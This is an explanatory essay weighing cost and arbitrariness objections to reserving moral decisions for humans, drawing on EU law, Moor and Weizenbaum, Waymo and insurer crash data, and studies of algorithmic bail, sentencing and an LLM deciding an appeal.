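# Cost and arbitrariness objections to reserving moral decisions for humans

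## What does it mean to reserve a moral decision for humans, and what do critics object to?

Reserving a moral decision for humans means requiring a person to make it, even if a machine would make it better. People have proposed such rules for jailing defendants, rationing medical care and killing in war. Critics object that the rules lead to more deaths and less fairness, and that nobody has given a good reason for ending delegation at those particular decisions. The argument dates from the 1970s, and heads of government have now joined it. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His call stops short of reserving decisions for humans, since people can keep control of a machine, in the sense of being able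 to switch it off, and still let it decide who gets a kidney.

A moral decision settles whose interests give way, or what someone deserves, and not only what is true or likely. In a bail case, for example, how likely the defendant is to be arrested again before trial is a question of fact, and a statistical model may answer it well. Whether a one-in-five chance is enough to lock up someone whom no court has convicted is a moral question, because either the defendant's liberty or the safety of possible victims has to give way. In practice the two questions are answered together. If a program outputs "detain" for every score above some threshold, whoever set the threshold has also answered the moral question, perhaps without noticing.

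A decision is reserved if a rule keeps it for humans however well machines perform, and delegable if a machine may make it once it performs well enough. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people could make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority. A rule that reserves a decision for humans denies machines the power to make it, though they may have the ability.

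### Three forms of reservation

A ban forbids machines from making the decision, though a human may still consult one. Under a human final say, a machine recommends a decision, and a human either must approve it or may overrule it. A right to human review on request lets the machine decide, but the person affected can have a human review the case. Review on request is by far the cheapest of the three because humans see only the cases that people contest, but for the same reason it reserves the least for humans.

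European Union law has examples of all three, though none is pure. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It is worded as a right, but the lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads it as a prohibition in principle, and on that reading it is a ban. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. None of these exceptions refers to how well the machine decides. When an exception applies, the ban can become review on request. Ireland's Data Protection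 Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the right to obtain human intervention among the possible safeguards.

Article 22 still applies in the EU, but its wording is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the package would let a firm automate a decision that a contract requires even where a human could have made it. Member states were less enthusiastic. An early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. The Council settled its position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance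 on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks on a final law still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own. Britain has replaced Article 22 with its own section, *Automated individual decision-making*, which counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful" matters a good deal, because a clerk who approves everything the software proposes is, in some sense, involved.

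The nearest thing in EU law to a human final say is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers can therefore overrule the system, but they don't have to approve each output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may lift that requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work. These duties are not yet binding, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028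 for those under Annex I.

The two articles rest on different kinds of reasons. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If human overseers made a system more dangerous, that aim would be a reason not to use them. Helbing connects Article 22 with human dignity and with protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision, a concern that a lower error rate does not obviously address.

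### "Even if AI judges better"

Some people oppose AI sentencing because the software is biased or misreads unusual cases. Those objections apply only to that software, and they no longer hold once better software replaces it. The clause "even if AI judges better" is a way to set all such objections aside. It means assuming that AI would do better by some outcome metric (a measured result, such as crashes or rearrests), then considering whether any objection is left. Many people who say they want human judges may find that they have no remaining objection because they wanted good judges, whether human or not.

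A defender of reserved decisions therefore needs a reason that has nothing to do with incompetence. Four are common:

- Dignity: a person facing prison or death is owed the attention of someone who can grasp what that means.
- Responsibility: somebody must answer for the decision, and a machine cannot be blamed, punished or sued.
- Legitimacy: power over others needs authorisation, which a judge's office carries and a piece of software does not.
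- Self-government: a community that no longer makes its own moral choices no longer rules itself, however good the choices are.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, objects that computers lack consciousness, not that they will make morally worse decisions. It argues that a computer might come to "know" that torture is wrong, but that this knowledge would stay superficial without consciousness, since humans know it partly from having felt pain. The objection is related to the dignity argument, and it depends on a claim about machine minds that could turn out to be false.

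### Weizenbaum, Moor and Conitzer

Joseph Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he had come to think that there were things computers should not do. One of his examples, which Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes, is a system that interviews people applying to a psychiatric clinic and writes up their profiles, with charts and commentary. Weizenbaum granted that engineers could build it, but asked whether it was appropriate to hand the job over. His question rested on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can in the end write down, whereas choosing takes judgement, which draws on things like emotion that are not mathematical.

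In the passage that Moor later attacked, Weizenbaum wrote of judicial and psychiatric decisions that computers "ought not be given such tasks". He allowed that they might sometimes arrive at correct answers, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". So something close to the "even if" clause was there from the start, though Weizenbaum conceded only that computers might make some correct decisions, not that they might make better ones overall.

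Moor replied that competence is an empirical matter. We can check the record of hits and misses when standards are clear, as in betting on horses, and look harder at the justifications when they are fuzzy, as in grading essays. He cited MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of the recommendations acceptable. Moor thought a computer judge might one day offer justifications as good as any human's, from detailed precedent to a theory of justice. Perhaps it never will, but he saw no basis for Weizenbaum's word "necessarily". He also didn't think computers could be ruled out just for being outsiders to human life. A visiting physician may treat a community's illnesses better than anybody in it, and a computer may know a great deal about infections without ever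 catching one.

This seems right. It defeats Weizenbaum's argument that the machine's grounds must be unacceptable, but it doesn't rule out other arguments for his conclusion. Moor knew that a question of values remained once the question of competence was settled. He addressed it by testing three blanket rules, and he rejected all of them.

Moor argued against three proposed rules for limiting computer decisions. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions humans want to make. He agreed that people get pleasure and freedom from deciding for themselves, but if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, he saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide. He also rejected reserving for humans the decisions they make more competently, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of competence. Against the rule that humans must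 always be able to override a computer's decisions, Moor imagined a world in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computer drivers kill far fewer, and accidents rise sharply whenever a human takes back control. He thought both morality and prudence would favour removing the override in that world.

Moor thought we should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and ask, case by case, whether it serves our goals and values better. His one permanent exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because we judge every other decision by those goals and values. He thought this exception would limit computers very little.

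Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that Moor's exception can be maintained, because nobody can keep values out of computer decision-making. If Johnson is right, either the exception expands to cover a great many everyday decisions, or machines are already doing some of what Moor wanted to forbid.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2024) gives examples of this kind in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*. When a crash happens ahead of a self-driving car, the car must brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. Handing control to a passenger who has not been watching the road does little good. In a kidney exchange, an algorithm searches an enormous number of ways to match donors with patients, and somebody has to decide whether the only aim is to maximize transplants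 or whether factors such as age or having dependants should count. A committee could choose from a shortlist drawn up by the program, but if the program does no moral reasoning of its own, the best option may not be on the list.

Conitzer gives seven reasons for automating some moral decisions: speed, complex optimisation, scale (nobody can review every sensitive advertisement that millions of users see), better models of consequences, a more transparent process, the weakness of human judgement under fatigue, drink or self-interest, and lower cost. The transparency argument also counts against giving humans the final say. Auditors can test a program on as many inputs as they like, and nobody can bribe it, but letting officials overrule it case by case loses much of that benefit. Conitzer raises the possibility of allowing an override only when a supermajority of human judges wants one.

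Economy differs from Conitzer's other reasons for using AI because a defender of human decisions can object to it on ordinary grounds of quality, without the "even if" clause. His example is a government health hotline that uses AI because it is cheaper, although callers would do better with a trained person. Conitzer does not argue that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of his cases, and he describes risks for each reason. For instance, he sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be when a machine acts too fast for review.

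### The objections

Moor's imaginary roads contain the cost objection in miniature. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Machines would make some moral decisions better than humans do, in the sense that fewer people would die, suffer injury or suffer injustice.
2. A rule that reserves those decisions for humans therefore causes deaths, injuries or injustices that we could have avoided.
3. What the rule preserves is not valuable enough to justify harm on that scale to the people who suffer it.
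4. It is wrong to keep a rule that causes serious, avoidable harm without such a justification.
5. So it is wrong to reserve those decisions for humans.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that needs separate evidence for roads, courts and hospitals. Anyone who defends reservation "even if AI judges better" has accepted it and cannot later object that the AI may not judge better. Premise 2 is more contestable than it looks. It assumes that a good machine would take over if the rule were removed, and that giving humans the final say could not secure the same gains. The second assumption depends on how well human reviewers perform. A legislator who forbids a life-saving device is actively blocking it, so it is a weak defence to say that the rule merely fails to prevent harm.

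The moral dispute is mostly about premise 3. Critics suspect that, apart from accuracy, the only value left is symbolic, meaning the worth a practice has for what it expresses rather than for what it brings about. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has raised a similar doubt about the proposed right to a human decision. The premise is also comparative. It is easy to accept where the machine would save thousands of lives and much harder where it would lower an error rate by one percentage point, so someone could consistently accept the argument for driving and reject it for sentencing.

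Critics who raise the arbitrariness objection question why the line should be drawn around humans, around present practice, or in any particular place. The objection doesn't depend on casualty figures, and it would have some force even if machines only performed as well as humans. It has three versions.

- Human chauvinism is favouring humans over others for being human, without a further relevant reason. If a machine weighs the same considerations at least as well as a judge does, critics say, pointing out that it is not human only restates the preference.
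- Status quo bias is preferring an option because it is the present arrangement. Humans sentence and ration today because until recently nothing else could, and critics propose a reversal test, which asks whether we would also reject a change in the opposite direction, to find out whether the preference rests on anything more than habit.
- The remaining complaint is that nobody can say where the boundary lies. Reserve every decision with moral content and the rule forbids a self-driving car to choose between braking and swerving; reserve only the grave ones and somebody has to explain why a prison sentence is grave and a choice between two possible collisions is not.

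## What does a human-driver rule cost on the road?

Moor imagined roads on which computers drive more safely than people, and several American cities now have something close. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that amounts to 55 fewer such crashes, a 95% reduction.

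The human figure, usually called the benchmark, is an estimate, because nobody knows how many crashes people would have had on the same miles. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its taxis have driven little. It then reweights the result towards the neighbourhoods its taxis use most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. A crash counts as serious if the police recorded that anyone involved died or had an incapacitating injury, regardless of fault.

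The difference between the two rates is 0.20 serious crashes per million miles, or one crash avoided for every five million miles that a Waymo drives in place of a person. The company's percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that the taxis had three. Three is a small count, but even if the taxis' true rate would normally produce nine, about the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be around 85%. The count could also rise a little, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it doesn't have the police report by the time it publishes.

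When a city forbids driverless cars, the number of additional serious crashes depends on how far the cars would have driven and how dangerous the city's streets are. In Atlanta, Waymo's taxis had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. If a ban had left those miles to human drivers, they would have had about two. For a larger fleet that would have driven 50 million miles a year, a ban would lead to about ten more serious crashes a year at the average rate, but only four or five on streets like Phoenix's, and eighteen or nineteen on streets like San Francisco's.

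This calculation assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human-driven one. A taxi ride that replaces a bus trip adds a little risk, and so does an empty run across town to collect a passenger. But it would take a lot of extra traffic to cancel the gain, since by Waymo's figures a human-driven mile carries more than five times the risk of a crash with any injury. Multiplying 0.20 by all the miles driven in a city would overstate the gain from replacing every human driver, because the benchmark counts vehicles in crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and a collision between two human drivers is counted twice. Counting vehicles is still the right way to compare a small driverless fleet with the human drivers around it.

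### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body backed by American insurers, has made its own count, which helps because a company's account of its own safety invites suspicion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a rate 68% lower than the human drivers' 4.06.

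Deciding which incidents to count was hard because federal rules made operators report contacts as slight as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people never tell the police about more than half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the narrative of each incident and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company's name on its side. An airbag deployment was enough to make a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually was not.

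They began with 1,692 federal records from all operators. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and discarding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 with usable narratives. At least two of the three authors had to agree on how to code each one, and all three discussed the cases where this failed. They judged 159 to be reportable, counting every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the result against the automated vehicles. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. They concede that the judgements are subjective, but they checked them against police involvement, which the records mentioned for 68% of the crashes coded as reportable and 16% of the others.

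The table sets Waymo's serious-injury rates, through June 2026, beside the insurers' police-reportable rates for 2021 to 2024. All are crashes per million miles.

| City | Serious injury, driverless | Serious injury, human | Police-reportable, driverless | Police-reportable, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
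| Austin | 0.00 | 0.17 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Atlanta | 0.00 | 0.22 | not studied | not studied |
| All | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo came out 3% worse in Austin in the insurers' study, but that result can be set aside because it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles. The advantage of only 35% that the insurers found for Waymo in San Francisco is probably too low, because they compared its cars, which kept mostly to the city itself, with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. San Francisco's human drivers are the safest of the four cities in the insurers' data but the most dangerous of the five in Waymo's data, which is based on the streets its taxis use.

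Waymo's figures show an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury, and the insurers' figures show 81%. The human crash rates they use as benchmarks differ much more. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 per million miles, after reweighting by neighbourhood and allowing for the 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49, with neither adjustment. The number of injury crashes avoided per million miles is therefore about 3.1 with Waymo's benchmark and 1.2 with Teoh's. The studies also cover different periods and cities, but the choice of benchmark can more than double an estimate of the casualties from a ban.

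### Gaps in the record

Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers in the insurers' data had 22% of their police-reported crashes. Neither provides much evidence about deaths either. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and says it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison to reach statistical significance. The insurers found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers in their data had only about one fatal crash per 50 million miles.

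Of the 64 Waymos in the insurers' count, 31 were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This lowers Waymo's injury rate, but it can't explain most of the gap, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% below the benchmark.

A more serious complaint is that the benchmark is the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, texting or furious. Waymo says it can't compute a reliable rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired. But the average is the right comparison for the cost of a ban, because a law that requires human drivers would not keep the impaired ones off the road. A sober benchmark would matter to someone who thought that stricter policing of drink-driving could save the same people without self-driving cars. Waymo's fleet is also modern, which could skew the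 comparison, but an insurance-claims study that the company cites found that its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars of model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all cars.

Waymo's software also keeps changing, and the company pools all its driverless miles, so its record combines successive systems, some of them now retired. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) and adds that remote staff still help the cars out of trouble. The record also covers only Waymo, and other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Insurers counted 41 driverless crashes for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but the distance its cars drove is unknown. A law about "driverless cars" therefore covers companies whose crash rates outsiders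 can't calculate.

None of this looks big enough to close the 80% gap on city streets. Studies have not yet established a gap on freeways or in deaths.

### What waiting was supposed to cost

In 2017, before driverless cars had a safety record to argue about, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modeled how many lives would be lost by keeping the cars off the roads until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait for near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer.

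Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in most of them it did so in the short run as well. Much of that follows from an assumption that the cars improve by driving, so that putting more of them on the road makes them safer sooner. (Kalra's husband ran a self-driving start-up at the time; RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

Later data fit some of the model's assumptions better than others. In the model, the hard choice was whether to accept cars barely better than human drivers so that they could learn. The public never faced quite that choice with Waymo, whose cut in serious-injury crashes on surface streets already exceeds the 90% that RAND treated as near perfection, though RAND was counting deaths. RAND also expected the cars to spread through household purchases, but companies run them as taxis, and Waymo had only about 4,000 in September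 2026, in a country with 298 million registered vehicles.

There is little evidence that the cars get safer with mileage. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% estimate with earlier estimates of 64% for Google's cars in 2017 and 55% for Waymo's in 2024, and conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety while moving into new areas. The methods differ, so the comparison is a weak test, but it doesn't show the steep improvement in the model.

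Kalra also thought the best time to introduce self-driving cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", and warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry. Later events support that warning. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash was enough to shut down the company's self-driving programme.

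RAND compared introducing automated cars early with introducing them late. A permanent human-driver rule would exclude them altogether. Under the first scenario's assumptions, that would lose the chance to save all 1.1 million lives, so the rule needs a much better justification than a delay does.

### The rules people have proposed

Minneapolis came close to a human-driver rule in the autumn of 2026. Four council members proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026). Boston councillors had proposed something similar a year earlier. The Minneapolis sponsors cited traffic safety and the income of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers (Timar-Wilcox, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated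 cars*, 2026).

The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and the mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed it. On 15 October the council's attempt to override the veto got seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). The rule is not in force, though its backers say they will try again. Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had no paying customers there.

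Under the ordinance, the machine would still have done the driving. A Waymo with a bored monitor in it might crash about as rarely as one without, so any additional injuries would have come indirectly, through the wage bill. Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban, and Waymo a "de facto ban". If they are right, the figure of one serious crash per five million miles applies to all the miles Waymo would then not have driven. If Waymo had paid the monitors and kept operating, the cost would have been mostly money.

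In Massachusetts the motive was jobs. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after labour groups objected, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relaying reporting by the *Boston Globe*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had also withdrawn a plan to allow driverless cars outside New York City after taxi drivers, labour groups and some legislators opposed it, *Newsday* reported.

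Eric Paley, the Massachusetts economic development secretary who met the unions, had earlier put the cost objection bluntly. Paley called adopting driverless cars a "moral imperative" and asked whether we would withhold an inoculation that could keep 80% of people out of the emergency room because we were worried about emergency-room workers (Agency Checklists, 2026). Paley, a former investor in Uber and Cruise, was relying on a claim about fatal crashes that Waymo's figures do not yet support. The figures do support the claim for serious injuries, and the analogy works just as well with those. It is weaker on jobs, because a state can compensate drivers who lose their work and still allow the cars, and the unions are complaining partly that nobody has offered compensation.

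On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways on safety grounds, after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three had done so that month on one highway near Burlingame, and another car appeared to try to get round a Highway Patrol traffic break. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and said the restriction would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua reported on 18 November, but its taxis kept running on surface streets.

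California thus treats freeway driving as a task that can be delegated to machines. The Minneapolis ordinance comes closer to reserving driving for humans, because its reported terms included no exemption that would have let a car that never crashed go without a human monitor. But its sponsors were defending wages as well as safety. The main parties in these disputes did not argue that steering a car is a moral act that belongs to human beings.

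### Is driving a moral decision?

Even if a city required human drivers on moral grounds, it is not obvious that the 55 crashes would result from its moral principle, because most of the gain from driverless cars comes from crashes in which the moral question hardly arises. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its taxis had 15. For single-vehicle crashes the figures were 72 and 2. The insurers found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people do. Avoiding such crashes takes attention and quick reactions. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, contrasts the cars with people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A drowsy driver who drifts off the road is not weighing anyone's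 interests at all.

On this view, the figures measure what is lost by reserving driving for humans, and driving need not count as a moral decision. A defender of reserved decisions can go further and keep the moral part for people. A legislature could decide in advance how a car should treat its passengers and a pedestrian when it cannot protect both, and the car would then apply that rule. This would leave the moral choice to humans without giving up the safer streets.

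Critics can reply that the moral part of driving cannot be separated so easily from the rest. As Conitzer's example of braking or swerving showed, a passenger cannot take over in the last second. If a rule requires a person to make that choice when it arises, a person must already be driving, which brings back ordinary drowsiness and distraction. The rule reserves a rare choice for humans but leads to a great many common crashes, which is the kind of trade the cost objection is about.

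Their better reply is that these choices are frequent. A driving policy, meaning the settings that turn what the car senses into speed and steering, constantly distributes risk between people. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow street, moving further out makes the cyclist safer but brings the passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose the wider berth lowers the cyclist's risk of injury by two in a million and raises the passengers' by one in a million. Over a million such manoeuvres, that setting means two fewer injured cyclists and one more injured passenger. It puts some people's interests ahead of others', so by the definition used here it is a moral decision, and a machine carries it out thousands of times a day. Human drivers make the same trade-off without noticing, and nobody audits them. A legislature can set a general rule about passing cyclists, but it can't set the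 distance for every street, speed and width of lorry.

I find this persuasive as an account of driving, but it proves less against reservation than it seems to.

The record so far shows little conflict between groups of road users. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Nobody has shown whether the software's priorities or the physics of the crashes explain the differences, but all three groups are better off than they were with human drivers. (The insurers found no clear gain for cyclists, but they had data on only three crashes.) A harder case would be a fleet that halved injuries overall while injuring more pedestrians. Someone would then have to decide whether making passengers safer justifies injuring more pedestrians, which can't be determined from the crash total alone.

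So the cost objection about driving applies to anyone who would reserve for humans every decision that shifts risk from one person to another. Someone who wants human judges and human triage officers can still accept self-driving cars, provided they can explain why a machine may make decisions that spread a small risk over thousands of strangers but not ones that impose a large risk on a particular person.

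## What do human-only bail and sentencing decisions cost?

The harm from human-only bail and sentencing decisions is harder to count than crashes. Part of it comes from ordinary error, when judges jail people who would have caused no trouble and release others who do. The rest comes from noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, so that a defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

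The direct way to measure noise is to give many judges the same case. In a 1981 survey, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants, and all of them chose prison in only three cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that the survey's average sentence was 7.0 years and the standard deviation between judges for the same case was 3.4 years.

Judges may take less care in a survey, where the defendants are invented and nobody goes to prison. Real courts that assign cases at random provide a second test. Each judge should get much the same mix of defendants, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith used this method on federal courts in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87,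 and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, after sentencing guidelines had come in. These figures understate the noise, because two judges with identical averages can still disagree about every defendant if one is harsh on fraud and the other on drugs. The economist Mullainathan adds that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, which a comparison of averages can't detect.

The fall in noise after the guidelines shows that a legislature can make sentencing more consistent without handing any decisions to a machine. The legislature can later reverse such a reform, and courts can weaken it, as the Supreme Court did in 2005 when it made the federal guidelines advisory.

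### Ranking defendants for release

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of the harm done by judges' ordinary errors. The researchers chose bail because, to an unusual degree, the decision depends on prediction alone. New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

1. The researchers took five years of New York City arrests, from late 2008 to late 2013, and kept the roughly 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide on release. Judges let about 74% of these defendants go.
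2. They trained a program on released defendants, the only ones who had a chance to miss a hearing. From the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, it estimated the probability of failing to appear.
3. They applied the program to cases it had not seen and ranked the defendants from safest to riskiest.
4. They simulated a rule that releases the safest defendant first and works up the list until it reaches a chosen stopping point.

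If the rule is set to jail as many people as the judges did, crime falls by up to 24.7%. If it is set to allow as much crime as the judges did, the number of people jailed falls by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though other categories, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation. The judges jailed about 264 of every 1,000 defendants. Under the rule, that number could have been about 153 with no more missed hearings, so about 111 more people could have waited for trial at home.

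The gain comes from ranking defendants by risk more accurately. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Judges also jailed people whom the program ranked among the least risky. Strictness or leniency alone would not produce this pattern, because a judge who differed from the program only in that way would jail more or fewer people but still start with the riskiest.

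These results come from a simulation, and they are stated as "up to" figures because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to eliminate a gap this large.

The simulation doesn't establish how risky a defendant must be before a court should refuse release. Setting that threshold is the moral part of a bail decision, and a legislature could do it while a program ranks defendants by risk. Someone who wants to reserve moral decisions for humans can accept this division and avoid most of the harm of human-only decisions. But judges would then need a reason other than risk to decide an individual case differently, such as a sick child at home, which New York's bail law didn't list as a reason for release.

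### When judges overrule the score

Many American courts already show judges a risk score and let them depart from it. If judges departed only when they had relevant information that the score left out, this arrangement would produce better decisions than judges or scores alone.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tests whether judges who override an algorithm's bail recommendations make better decisions than the algorithm would. According to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data cover October 2016 to March 2020 in one American city where an algorithm gave judges a risk score and a recommendation. Judges who release fewer people will see less misconduct even if their judgment is no better, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On this measure, a judge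 who overrides only from general leniency will match the algorithm, one who spots real dangers will beat it, and one who is distracted by the wrong things will do worse.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

Critics can fairly say that most judges' discretion made bail decisions worse in that city. But the tenth of judges whose discretion improved decisions weaken the critics' case, since their results suggest that people in the courtroom can sometimes see what a score misses. A court could respond by letting only those judges override the score. That would be sensible, but it would not strictly reserve the decision for humans, because judges would have to outperform the machine to hold that power.

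The evidence from parole is more favorable to human discretion. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used the random assignment of parole officers to study departures from the supervision level that a risk score suggests. When officers moved a parolee to a higher level, reoffending consistently fell. This may be because officers can tell which parolees need closer supervision, or only because closer supervision reduces reoffending for almost anyone. In the second case, an algorithm with a lower threshold would have done as well.

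Judges also respond to a score for reasons other than the information in it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions in marginal cases rose by 30–40%, apparently because the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if the release went wrong. In felony sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that scores lengthened sentences for high-risk defendants and shortened them for low-risk ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. New York's 24.7% therefore measures what a program could do if it made the decision, and courts that only show judges a score shouldn't expect the same result.

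### Language models on the bench

A risk score estimates how likely one future outcome is. Judges also interpret statutes, weigh precedents and give reasons, and legal scholars have begun to test language models on these tasks.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army, and the appeal depended on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes. The case had four versions, which varied whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the general was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. His character had little or no bearing on the legal point.

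GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. It was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported reversal, and the general's character made no significant difference. Precedent had no significant effect on the judges, but they were 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction when the general was unsympathetic. When the general was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. The split among those judges is another measure of noise, since they all had the same defendant, file and precedent. However, there were only 31 judges across all four versions, and they had an hour for a case that would normally take far longer.

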